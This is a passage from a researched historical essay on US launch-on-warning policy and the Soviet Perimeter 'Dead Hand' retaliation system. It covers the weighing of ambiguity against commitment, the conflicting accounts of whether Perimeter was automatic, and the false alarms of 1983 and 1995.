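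Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that a launch-on-warning posture could be accident-prone. Kissinger replied that the government could set up its command system to guard against such a launch but should never say so in public. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that for years the policy had been to give the Soviets no assurances, though Smith's use of Laird's statement in 1970 had come close to one. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, added that it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". William Colby, the director of the CIA, said it could be a problem.

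Kissinger then set out two principles, that the United States would never launch without the president's authority and that the Soviets "must never be able to calculate" that it had ruled out launching on warning. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, agreed that officials must never remove the ambiguity. The president would thus keep the power not to launch, and the Soviets would have to guess whether he would use it. The State Department left this exchange out when it later published the National Security Council minutes.

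Some Pentagon officials wanted to show Moscow more. The Air Force proposed launching a Minuteman missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in response to warning data from a satellite. Wallace Henderson, a defence official who generally supported the plan, wrote that it would "add credibility" to the department's statements that it could launch on warning. He also warned that it might revive "emotional responses" in Congress. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defence secretary, cancelled the test. The Archive suggests he may have found it too controversial.

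This proposal comes closest in the American record to following the advice that a commitment should be visible. But a test launch would have shown only that the United States could launch on warning, not that it would have to. Ellsworth chose to keep Congress quiet rather than send a clearer signal.

### How the option got into the war plan

The Carter administration reviewed its nuclear strategy in 1977 and 1978. A Pentagon study from June 1978 found that a credible ability to launch under attack might create "great uncertainty" among Soviet leaders, but could not replace better-protected missiles. That October Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, wrote a paper for the department's leaders, which Burr published decades later. Slocombe thought it useful to remind the Soviets that they could not count on the United States ruling out launch on warning. But he called relying on it "not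 an acceptable option" for military, technical and political reasons and, he believed, moral ones.

Brown, now defence secretary, turned this compromise into an instruction. He approved launching under attack as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence", which would use only land-based missiles and be ready in 1981 or 1982. Planners added the option sooner, in SIOP-5D, the version of the war plan that took effect on 1 October 1979.

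Colonel Odom asked Brzezinski to have Brown revoke the new option, but the Archive thinks his memo probably never left Brzezinski's desk. Earlier that year, in *The Targeting Study Desired Outcomes*, Odom (1979) had complained of a "1914" posture, meaning one big, irreversible war plan that could not serve any conceivable war aim. He now objected that the warning system was "just not good enough" for a president to know that the missile fields were under attack. He also argued that the planners had aimed the missiles at empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets, which could provoke a major Soviet response for little gain. Finally, he warned that if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the blast and radiation from the first warheads would destroy many of those that followed.

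In July 1980 Carter signed PD-59, a directive on nuclear war planning (Office of the Historian, *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*). It kept the policy "not to rely on launching nuclear weapons on warning", but ordered planning for vulnerable missiles to give the president "the option of so launching". Members of the National Security Council staff had objected that this was "operationally a very dangerous thing". Much of PD-59 reached the newspapers, but the National Security Archive notes that this option never did. Iklé had already made his objections public in "The Growing Risk of War by Accident", which the *Washington Post* published on 24 June 1980, three weeks after a faulty chip had twice sent SAC's bomber crews to their aircraft.

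In 1981 Reagan replaced Carter's PD-59 with another secret directive, NSDD 13, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*. Under it, the United States would not rely on launching forces "in an irrevocable manner" on warning, which appeared to rule out missiles but not bombers. The same sentence required the United States to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond". Reagan's directive put more weight on Soviet uncertainty than Carter's, which had stressed the president's options, but both left the president free to decline to launch.

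The directives may reveal more about the presidents who signed them than about the forces. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, recalled practising launch on warning about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, more than five years before the option entered the war plan, and said that the whole force and command system were "geared to this timing". During the 1980s the planners expanded the option from Minuteman alone to include bombers and submarine missiles. SAC had persuaded Brown that a smaller attack could not achieve the plan's objectives, so the expansion came more from the target list than from any theory of deterrence. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, describes war planners in Nebraska who worked with little civilian scrutiny and produced plans that differed from what Carter and Reagan had asked for. Civilians at the Pentagon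 gained some control only in the mid-1980s.

A president could therefore have ended up more constrained than his own directive intended. If the procedures, training and target list all assumed an early launch, a president who chose to ride out an attack would have had to improvise with whatever forces survived. The evidence suggests that any such loss of freedom built up through military planning, and that nobody chose it to impress Moscow.

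### Why it outlived its critics

As a candidate in May 2000, George W. Bush called the ability to launch within minutes an "unnecessary vestige of cold-war confrontation" and warned that it risked accidental or unauthorised launches. As president, Barack Obama called for launch under attack to play a smaller role in American planning. Both left the posture in place. The Archive guesses that they wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

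Bush also faced a legal obstacle to taking the missiles off alert. Burr pointed out in 2001 that since 1996 Congress had prohibited the executive branch from doing so on its own authority. This law constrained a president more plainly than anything in the war plans, but it covered only the missiles' alert status. A president who received a warning could still decline to launch.

The merits of the option are still disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *De-MIRVing Submarines Cuts the Nuclear Gordian Knot* (1998) argued that the United States was maintaining a quick-launch posture by continuing to aim at urgent targets in Russia, and that this pushed the Russians to keep their own decaying forces ready to fire on warning. More recently, War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* defended the option with the argument Brown made in 1970, that it creates the uncertainty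 needed to deter a first strike. The article considers a Russian first strike highly unlikely unless Russia first builds up a much larger arsenal than America's, but says the option would then matter even more, because the attack would use up a smaller share of Russia's warheads.

### How much work uncertainty can do

Kissinger's figures give a rough idea of how far doubt could discourage an attack on the silos. The United States had 1,000 Minutemen, and he expected about 150 to survive if the president rode out the attack. Suppose a Soviet planner put the chance of launch on warning at one in five. On average, he would expect about 320 missiles to escape destruction, more than twice the 150 expected if the president waited. He would probably worry less about the average than about the one chance in five that his warheads would land on empty silos with the whole American force already in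 the air. Nobody would plan a strike at those odds if its purpose was to disarm the enemy.

A binding commitment would have raised the one-in-five chance to a certainty, but the extra deterrence might have been small because the Soviets also had to consider the rest of the American forces. Colby told the 1975 meeting that 3,000 to 4,000 warheads, not counting those on bombers, would survive a surprise attack, most of them on submarines. He said 600 to 800 were enough to destroy the Soviet population. Kissinger said there was no strategic need for more surviving warheads, only a "perceived need".

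Doubt about whether the president would retaliate at all is harder to deal with. Kissinger insisted that only the president could order a launch, so the Soviets had to guess one person's preferences. Schelling thought this was a weak kind of uncertainty, and Scowcroft's remark about appearing irrational can be read as an attempt to make up for that weakness.

A threat to launch on warning may be even less credible than a threat to retaliate later. The president would have to order the deaths of millions before any American had died, based on sensors that had been wrong before. In 1970 a Pentagon advisory panel wrote that possibly "no President could be sure" an attack was in progress, or that retaliation was justified, until nuclear explosions had confirmed it. But a president who waited might lose the missiles, and a Soviet planner could not know which risk the president would take.

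The president had shared the decision in one case. Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies, an arrangement known as predelegation. In principle this could have created the right kind of uncertainty, since a Soviet attacker who killed the president could not be sure of having prevented a response. But the government kept these arrangements highly secret for many years, so they made retaliation more likely without giving Moscow a clear reason to expect it.

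Uncertainty also deters less than a commitment can. It made an attack on American silos look too risky, but it did nothing to persuade anyone that the United States would fight a nuclear war over Berlin. It didn't leave Moscow with the last chance to avoid disaster in a crisis, because the president could still back down. And it depended on the president having time to act, so a Soviet planner who thought he could destroy the American command network within a few minutes had less reason to worry about it.

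The United States still accepted much of the risk of a binding system. Soviet planners would take launch on warning seriously only if American missiles were on alert and their crews had practised. Those preparations could turn a false alarm into a launch, despite the directives not to rely on launch on warning. The benefit was probably modest, because so many American warheads were at sea.

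## How did the Soviet Perimeter system work, and who could stop it?

Perimeter gave the Soviet Union a way to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders or cut them off from their missiles. Blair (2014) wrote that each superpower could easily have decapitated the other, and that both kept this weakness a close secret. To address it, the Soviet Union put a small crew in a buried bunker, where they could fire rockets that would broadcast the launch order to any surviving missiles.

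Former Soviet officials agree about most of the equipment but disagree about whether it could fire without the crew. The nickname Dead Hand adds to the confusion. Many people use it for the whole system, but the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote the 2009 arms race history The Dead Hand, uses it only for a fully automatic version that he says the Soviets planned and then dropped.

### Rockets, sensors and a concrete globe

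Soviet launch orders normally travelled through command posts and communication lines that an attacker would try to destroy first. Perimeter's command rockets were a substitute for those lines. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book edited by Pavel Podvig, explains that a command rocket would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, continuously transmitting the launch order and the codes that authorised it. Submarines and bombers could probably also pick up the signal, directly or through relay stations.

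Missiles in silos could launch on this signal without any action by their crews. American crews had to carry out a launch order themselves, so a crew with doubts could hesitate. Perimeter could bypass Soviet crews who might have hesitated.

The Soviets converted existing missiles into command rockets, first the MR UR-100 (NATO's SS-17) and the Pioneer (SS-20), and later the RT-2PM. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, said that the silos for these rockets could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre. The figure for ordinary Soviet silos was a little over 100. John Hines interviewed Korobushin in 1992 for a Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

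Sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) lists light, seismic shock, radiation and changes in air density as the signals. Korobushin spoke of a combination of light, radioactivity and excess pressure. Requiring a combination makes a false alarm less likely, because an earthquake, for example, shakes the ground but produces no flash. If each of four kinds of sensor independently had a 1% chance of a false signal during a crisis, the chance of a false alarm would be nearly 4% if any one of them could trigger the system, and one in 100 million if all four were needed.

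That last number is correct only if the sensors fail independently, and the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 give reason to doubt that they do. A fault in shared computers or communication lines could put the same false reading on every channel. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin answered that the system was not switched on and that the military would activate it only during a crisis. That is a reasonable answer for peacetime, but an earthquake could also happen during a crisis.

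Hoffman described the bunker to Daily Kos (2009) as a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow, with three or four duty officers inside. He calls them "relatively junior" in his book, as quoted in The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*. Other people could probably also have acted after the leaders' deaths. Podvig's chapter mentions reserve command posts on aircraft and trains, and a huge one inside Yamantau Mountain that was apparently still unfinished in 1997.

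### When it went on duty

The command rockets came out of a longer effort to make retaliation possible. According to Burr and Savranskaya, political leaders in the late 1960s pressed the military and the arms industry to harden the silos and improve the command system, and command missiles were part of the result. Korobushin said that in 1977 "we developed" a system that could order missile launches, and he compared it to American flying command posts. Hoffman traces Perimeter itself to the late 1970s, when Soviet leaders had come to fear decapitation. Valery Yarynich, an officer and communications expert who later became one of Hoffman's main informants, worked on it in 1984, its last year of development.

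*The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) dates the important test to 13 November 1984. A command rocket sent a launch order to a second missile, which took off about forty minutes after the rocket did. The test showed that the radio link worked, but it could not show whether the sensors would recognise a nuclear attack or what officers in a bunker would do if the sensors detected one.

Accounts differ on when Perimeter entered service. Raz (2009) said on NPR that the Soviet Union built it in 1984, while The Independent dates its introduction to 1985. The later date is more plausible because the November 1984 test left only seven weeks of that year to put the system on duty. Korobushin's date of 1977 is too early for the complete system, but he may have meant an earlier arrangement in which the General Staff, the military's central planning body, would have fired the command rockets itself.

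### The preliminary command

Even without Perimeter, a Soviet leader had to issue a preliminary command before he could order a launch. According to Podvig's chapter, this connected all the links of the command system so that they could carry the launch order and the authorisation codes. Without it, the launch order probably could not go out. Only the supreme commander, the country's leader in his wartime role, could give the preliminary command, either when sensors reported an attack or earlier if the forces were already on high alert. A leader who received a warning could therefore respond at once without launching anything.

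The next safeguard was that officers could not transmit a launch order without a formal "missile attack" signal from the early-warning system. Normally, satellites would detect the enemy's missiles and radars would confirm them, but radar alone was enough for launches the satellites could not see. For a Soviet first strike, the supreme commander and the defence minister would have had to order staff at the central command post to create the signal by hand. According to the chapter, this prevented the supreme commander from deciding on a first strike alone.

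Korobushin was proud of how fast the rest of the process was. He said satellites gave about 30 minutes' notice of an attack, and radars confirmed it about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. An order from Moscow reached every launch site in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. By these figures, the leaders had almost 13 minutes to decide after the radars confirmed an attack, but only a little over a minute to cancel the order after giving it. By American estimates, launch took between three and 15 minutes from the decision, which left more time to cancel.

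The longer estimate of the time leaders had to decide applied only to missiles coming from the United States. According to Hoffman, the Kremlin feared that the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. Leaders who waited to confirm such an attack might have been killed before they could give any order.

Former insiders also disagree on how early the final order could be given. Korobushin said he had wanted a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches, and Podvig's chapter also lists launch on warning among the main Soviet options. An official of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons programmes, later maintained that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning and that leaders could give the order only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Part of the disagreement comes from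 a Russian term that literally means "retaliatory-meeting strike". Western writers often translate it as "launch on warning", but this official used it to mean launching under attack, after some warheads had exploded.

A leader who feared dying before he could decide had one more option. Along with the preliminary command, he could authorise the central command post or a reserve one to retaliate without him. Podvig's chapter gives three conditions for using this authority:

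1. The supreme commander had granted it in advance.
2. The command system's equipment confirmed that he was out of contact.
3. Sensors recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

If all three held, officers at the command post could launch with their own codes. Hoffman's checklist for the crew in the globe is almost the same: the switch is on, the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders are dead, and there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. This was a form of predelegation, like the authority Eisenhower gave some of his commanders, except that equipment helped establish whether the stated emergency had occurred.

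### Who could stop it at each stage

The table below is for the version with a crew and shows who held each of the three powers to stop.

| Stage | Decline | Cancel | Recall or destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, Perimeter off | Leaders, by leaving it off | Nothing to cancel | Nothing launched |
| Crisis, Perimeter on and authority granted | Leaders | Leaders, by switching it off | Nothing launched |
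| Nuclear explosions detected, leaders in contact | Leaders | Leaders | Nothing launched |
| Nuclear explosions detected, contact lost | Bunker crew | Bunker crew | Nothing launched |
| Command rockets transmitting | Perhaps submarine and bomber crews | No known means for silo missiles | No known means for the rockets |
| Missiles and bombers on their way | Too late | Too late | Bombers only, if a radio order could reach them |

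The leaders lost very little by switching Perimeter on, as long as they stayed alive and in contact. Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about the system for *Wired* in 2009, told Raz that after finding evidence of a nuclear hit, the system would try to contact the defence ministry and would shut itself off if anyone there answered. Podvig's chapter instead describes a check for contact with the supreme commander. If the supreme commander is dead but the ministry survives, the two accounts leave the decision to different people. In Thompson's version, the ministry's reply shuts Perimeter off and the surviving generals decide what to do. In the chapter's version, the central command post may already have the authority to launch.

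Once the lines went dead, the decision rested with the crew. Their checklist guarded well against the kind of false alarm the Americans had had, because a faulty chip in a warning computer cannot set off seismic sensors across the country. It worked less well against a small or accidental attack. A single stray warhead on Moscow could have caused both the explosion and the broken lines, and the officers would then have had to decide whether to start an all-out war over it. An American president might have had too little time to decide well, but the Soviet crew would have had too little information, because inside the sealed globe they would have had, in Hoffman's words, "no communications with the outside world".

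It is also unclear how much choice the officers had. Hoffman told Daily Kos that they were "empowered" to launch, which sounds more like permission than The Independent's review, where they press the button under certain conditions as if instructed to. In practice they could have refused, since nobody outside could force them. But people working through a checklist do not necessarily question it, and American duty officers had twice alerted their bomber crews in June 1980 because their instructions required it.

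Their refusal would have been the last reliable way to stop the silo missiles, because once the command rockets were in the air, those missiles could launch without their ground crews. A submarine crew might still have refused to fire, and a bomber crew could have turned back, but the land-based missiles carried much of the Soviet arsenal.

### Could it fire without the crew?

Soviet designers considered at least two ways of removing people from the last step of a launch. One, described in Podvig's chapter, was a kind of timer. A leader could activate Perimeter's command post at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. The leader would send that order if the warning turned out to be false, but if he was dead, nobody would send it. Under the American system, by contrast, no missiles would fly if the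 president sent no order.

Under this plan, leaders could still cancel a launch, but only over a communication line that could fail for many reasons. Suppose they activated the timer on a false alarm once every ten years, and the order to stop had a 1% chance of not getting through. The yearly chance of launching by mistake would be 0.1%, below the 0.6% limit in the first section's invented example. If the order had a 10% chance of not getting through, which is easy to imagine in a crisis with jammed radios or cut cables, the yearly chance would be 1%, above that limit. According to the chapter, those who decided how to deploy Perimeter considered the danger that nobody could stop the process, and by all indications the timer version never went into service.

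Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the main research institute of the Soviet missile industry, described a different design to Hines on 11 September 1993. He said he and his subordinates had designed an automatic launch system in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would fire the command rockets if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. He briefed his director, Iurii Mozzhorin, and Oleg Baklanov, a senior official in charge of the military industry, and both approved. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice, and in Surikov's account it was never built.

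Korobushin had told Hines almost the reverse nine months earlier. He said "Right now we have a system in place" that would automatically launch all the remaining missiles even if every command centre and every leader were gone. He called it Dead Hand and said that the sensors would set it off, with "no need for anyone to push a button". If Surikov was right, Korobushin had personally advised against the automatic system that he told Hines was in place.

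Both records are based on notes, and both men spoke Russian. Hines and colleagues ranked such records below taped transcripts but above summaries from memory. Some of the oddities in Korobushin's record may have arisen in the writing up. It begins in the present tense, with a system in place "right now", but then says that the sensors "would have" triggered it, as if he were describing a plan. Because the record is translated and does not give his exact words, it would be unwise to conclude much from its tenses.

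Korobushin was in a position to know, since he had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, and he gave details such as the strength of the silos. But he was answering a question about Carter's PD-59, and telling an American that it "would have been futile". He may therefore have had a reason to describe the system as automatic, because an invulnerable automatic response supported that claim better than one that depended on a few junior officers following a checklist.

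Surikov had less reason to mislead, since an engineer trying to impress a visitor would hardly invent a story in which a general had his design thrown out. He might have been mistaken about what happened afterwards, because an institute whose proposal has failed may not hear what another organisation goes on to build. He may also have misremembered dates and titles. Hines inferred that Akhromeyev made the decision after becoming chief of the General Staff on 6 September 1984. But Surikov called Baklanov the Central Committee secretary for military industry, a post Baklanov took up only in 1988. Either Surikov gave him a later title, or the Soviets were still considering an automatic trigger after Perimeter had gone on duty. Akhromeyev died in 1991 and could not settle the matter.

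Another official in the Hines interviews, General Andrian Danilevich, advised the chief of the General Staff on military doctrine. He said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems but "considered them too dangerous and unreliable and halted their development". He agreed with Surikov on the outcome, and his post was closer to Akhromeyev's decision than Surikov's was.

Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Communist Party department that supervised the arms industry, seems to have agreed with Korobushin. Burr and Savranskaya report that several interviewees said the automatic trigger was in place, to be activated only in a crisis. Of the four men they cite on the subject, Danilevich and Surikov denied this, which leaves Korobushin and Kataev. These two are not fully independent witnesses, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. Hines and his team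 tried to question people separately because colleagues might influence or intimidate one another.

Kataev said in that conversation that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and had kept someone on duty every night. This matters for how safe an automatic version would have been. Korobushin's reassurance was that the system stayed off except in a crisis, but if officials could regard several years in a row as a crisis, it might have stayed on for a long time. Kataev did not say that anyone ever switched it on.

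Western writers are divided in much the same way. Burr and Savranskaya cite a 2002 book by the military historian Steven Zaloga and a 2003 newspaper article by Bruce Blair for the view that Perimeter became operational with an automatic trigger. Blair had brought the system to public attention in October 1993 with "Russia's Doomsday Machine" in *The New York Times*. Yarynich replied in the same newspaper a few months later with "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". Hoffman, drawing partly on Yarynich, told Daily Kos that the Soviets drew up plans for complete automation but "backed off" and "built the human firewall" instead, because even they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers.

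Yarynich is probably the most valuable witness on the finished system, because he worked on it during the year of the test. However, Hoffman's account and Podvig's chapter should not count as wholly independent confirmation. Podvig's notes cite Blair's 1995 book on the Russian command system as the fullest description available, and also list two works by Yarynich and an article by Zaloga. Podvig thus had access to work from both sides of the argument, and concluded that the automatic version had never been deployed.

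Perimeter most likely went on duty with a crew in the bunker and without a trigger that could fire the command rockets by itself. The accounts of Surikov, from the missile industry, Danilevich, from the General Staff, and Yarynich, from military communications, all support this. Korobushin's statement is the best evidence against it, but he could easily have confused the crewed and automatic versions in an hour's conversation. Both had the same sensors and command rockets, and in both the silo missiles could launch without their crews. The only difference was whether the sensors' readings went to the officers in the bunker or straight to the rockets, and an outside observer could hardly have told which.

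## Was Perimeter meant to bind the Soviet leadership?

A commitment device can only influence a rival who knows about it, and the Soviet Union never told the United States that Perimeter existed. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, said he had never heard of the system. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, Moscow's own lead arms negotiator while engineers were developing it.

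*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reports that American intelligence watched the test of November 1984 but apparently saw nothing remarkable in it. Moscow only had to explain the test to make the system known. When Blair described the system nine years later, other specialists thought his account unlikely but not impossible, according to *Nuclear threat from beyond the grave* (Cornwell, 1993). If experts doubted the system even after reading about it, it can hardly have deterred anyone before Blair's account appeared.

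The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) nevertheless says the system was meant to enhance deterrence. If that is right, keeping it secret was a large mistake. Valery Yarynich, who had helped perfect Perimeter, called the secrecy "utter stupidity", David Hoffman recalled in an obituary carried by West Hawaii Today (2012).

### Why hide it?

Fear of sabotage partly explains why Moscow kept Perimeter secret. Thompson told Raz that the Americans might have found a way to disable, trick or destroy the system if they had known about it. But Moscow could have announced that a backup existed without revealing where the rockets were. Washington had told the Soviets about its own backup, the aircraft it kept in the air around the clock so that someone could order a launch if the ground command posts were destroyed. Moving aircraft are harder to target than silos, so Washington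 may have risked less by disclosing its backup.

Soviet officials also hid nearly everything else about their nuclear forces, including things that might have reassured the Americans. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, points out that Moscow never tried to explain that it had designed its command system for delayed retaliation. He doubts that Washington would have believed it anyway, since the Soviet no-first-use pledge of 1982 met with considerable scepticism. Because the Soviets kept so much secret, their hiding Perimeter is only weak evidence about why they built it.

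Better evidence comes from a Soviet official who did want to tell the Americans. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's Military Industry Department, complained in an internal document that not enough attention had been paid to a very important proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. The top command would activate it in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig (2006) published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* and remarked that Soviet planners had evidently understood the film's point. In a later paper, he adds that the idea did not have enough support among the leadership and that the command system never worked this way.

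At least one senior official understood that an automatic system deters only if the enemy knows about it. His proposal fitted Schelling's recipe, but the leadership did not pursue it. Perimeter went on duty the same year, with a crew and without an announcement. The document also makes Viktor Surikov's story about his rejected trigger easier to believe, because it shows that officials were still pressing for automation after Marshal Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff.

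### Revenge as a reason to wait

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, gave Thompson another explanation for the silence. They said the people Perimeter was meant to restrain were in Moscow. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" by assuring them that there would be revenge whatever happened.

A leader who expects the first American warheads to cut him off from his missiles has a reason to fire on a doubtful warning. If he trusts a backup to retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether any warheads explode. Yarynich said the Soviets had Perimeter "to avoid a tragic mistake". If a radar signal was ambiguous, leaders could switch the system on and wait, then switch it off if the signal turned out to be a flock of geese.

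Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose a leader thinks that starting a war over a false alarm would be exactly as bad as suffering a real attack without retaliating. Without a backup, he thinks that if he waits and the attack is real, there is a 90% chance that his country won't be able to retaliate. He will then launch if he is more than about 53% sure that the warning is real. If a backup cuts the chance of being unable to retaliate to 10%, he will launch only if he is more than about 91% sure. A single satellite warning might make him more than 53% sure, but probably not more than 91%.

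In this example, the sensors and command rockets protect the leader's power to decline to launch, which a commitment device is supposed to take away. Similarly, Horowitz (2026) expects that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

The historical evidence for this explanation has some weaknesses. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov gave their accounts about 25 years later, and Thompson cites no document from the time that gives restraint as the system's purpose. Thompson links the system to the Pershing II missiles that arrived in West Germany in December 1983, but Blair's sources dated the scheme to the 1970s. The Pershings may have made Perimeter more urgent, but they cannot have been the original reason for it.

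Yarynich's complaint about secrecy is also slightly at odds with his own account. If Perimeter was meant to calm people in Moscow, hiding it from Washington did not defeat that purpose. He may have thought that the Soviets were wasting a second benefit, since he told Thompson that Russia could still use the system to deter future enemies by making it public. Raz, interviewing Thompson, was doubtful for a different reason. The United States had publicised its missile defence plans as a deterrent, so Raz asked why the Soviets would not do the same with Perimeter. Thompson replied that the Soviets thought very differently about deterrence.

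General Korobushin's interview gives that reply some support. When John Hines asked whether Soviet strategists ever used the term "deterrence", Korobushin said that the leaders might have had such a concept, but that the military had based its calculations on how it would retaliate, "not on the idea of deterrence" (Hines and colleagues). But he then said that planners thought destroying 40 to 45% of the American economy would count as unacceptable damage, and it is hard to see why they needed that figure if nobody was thinking about deterrence.

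### Before, during or after the attack

How much the Soviet leaders needed restraining depends on what they planned to do when warned of an attack. Until the late 1960s they had not decided. Rival missile design bureaus then argued over which missiles to build and what strategy they should serve, a dispute known as the "small civil war", and the government appointed a commission to resolve it. The commission recommended riding out an attack and retaliating with the surviving missiles.

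According to Podvig, Soviet planners considered launch on warning at the same time and rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, so there was less need to launch quickly. Geography also left the Soviet Union without radars far enough forward to give its leaders time to decide. Satellites later made it possible to confirm an attack independently but added little time. The designers of the command system were also cautious about unauthorised launch, which they decided should be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

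Gennady Khromov was the Military-Industrial Commission official who denied that Moscow had ever relied on launch on warning. He distinguished three kinds of strike:

| Russian term | When the missiles leave | Place in Soviet plans, according to Khromov |
|---|---|---|
| *Vstrechnyy udar* | Before the first warhead lands | Moscow never relied on it |
| *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* | After the first explosions, during the attack | An added option, from the early 1980s |
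| *Otvetnyy udar* | After riding out the attack | The main option |

Khromov said riding out the attack was the main option because it demanded less of the forces and gave leaders more time. In his account, leaders used the minutes between the warning and the first impact to decide and prepare. An attacker could not be sure which of the two later strikes he would face. Khromov thought this would lower the attacker's confidence, much as Kissinger had hoped to lower Moscow's by keeping it uncertain.

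Preparing to launch during an attack was expensive, because the missiles would have to take off while warheads were exploding around them. Engineers toughened every part of the R-36M2, a heavy missile that NATO called the SS-18 Mod 5, from the electronics to the body. Its black coating apparently helped it fly through a mushroom cloud. Khromov said this programme cost as much as building the hardened silos had in the early 1970s.

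A government that expected to launch its missiles before incoming ones hit would have had little reason to pay for Perimeter. The spending is probably better evidence of what Soviet leaders expected than anyone's recollections, although it would also make sense if planners hoped to launch early but feared they would be too late.

Korobushin described a force that could launch earlier, as soon as it detected enemy launches. He and Khromov both used the term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, but they meant different things by it. Korobushin's timings don't fit Khromov's definition, because even if the leaders took 10 minutes to decide after radar had confirmed an attack, Soviet missiles would be in the air nearly three minutes before the first explosion.

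Korobushin and Khromov may still both have been right, since Korobushin described what the control systems could do and Khromov described when leaders would use them. Podvig accepts that the system made a true launch on warning technically possible, though extremely risky. Similarly, American crews rehearsed launch on warning while presidents signed directives not to rely on it. Blair's 1993 statement that the Russians kept thousands of warheads ready for immediate launch is also about capability. However, Podvig's view of Soviet plans depends heavily on what Khromov and Yarynich told him or wrote, so it does not independently confirm their accounts.

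Surikov's account is harder to reconcile with Khromov's. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was preemption, meaning striking first when an attack seemed imminent (Hines and colleagues). Korobushin denied that anyone on the Soviet side was capable of starting a nuclear war, citing what he said were standing orders to blow up the missile silos without firing the missiles if a conventional attack threatened to overrun them. Podvig likewise finds no Soviet plan for a first strike on American strategic forces.

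Surikov said that well-informed leaders favoured preemption because they did not trust their communications, launch systems and missiles to survive an attack and respond. Perimeter addressed part of that worry. If Surikov was right about the leaders' views, a reliable way to send the launch order after an attack would have removed one of the main arguments for striking first. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov gave a similar account of the system's purpose.

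Soviet war aims also made it easier to wait. American planners had urgent targets to hit, but Soviet planners mainly wanted to be able to destroy a fairly small set of targets in retaliation. One document Podvig cites assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Under that plan, getting the launch order through mattered more than launching quickly.

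### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had formally entered service nine months earlier reported several missiles coming from the United States. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) follows the standard account, in which the rules called for a nuclear attack in return and Petrov, the duty officer, saved the world by deciding not to report the launches to his superiors.

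Podvig gives a different account, in which the computer's alarm appears to have gone automatically up the chain of command to the General Staff, and Petrov's contribution was to report that he thought it was false. His crew had checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellite showed no launch. He also reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and that a surprise attack was unlikely, and he knew that the new system was unreliable. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

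If leaders had to wait for explosions, a false alarm could not have led straight to a launch. They could at most have issued the preliminary command, and Podvig has found no evidence that the General Staff was considering even that. He thinks the higher command posts would probably have recognised the mistake even without Petrov. Korobushin's faster procedure would also have given some protection, because it required radar to confirm the satellite warning, and the radars would have detected no missiles.

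There was still some danger. Soviet policy was to wait for explosions, but Podvig's account implies that once the preliminary command had gone out, nothing physical would have stopped the leaders from launching before then. Petrov did not know how his superiors would react, and dismissing the alarm took courage, especially as the designers were proud that their computers made the assessment without human help. But the episode was probably not as close to war as the BBC's version implies.

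A real rocket set off the alarm of 25 January 1995. Norwegian scientists had launched a Black Brant XII from the island of Andøya to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than anything they had fired from there before, and a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it as it climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators.

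*Strategic Command and Control*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the Russians mistook the rocket for an American submarine missile for a few minutes and that the alert activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it. Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin a day later.

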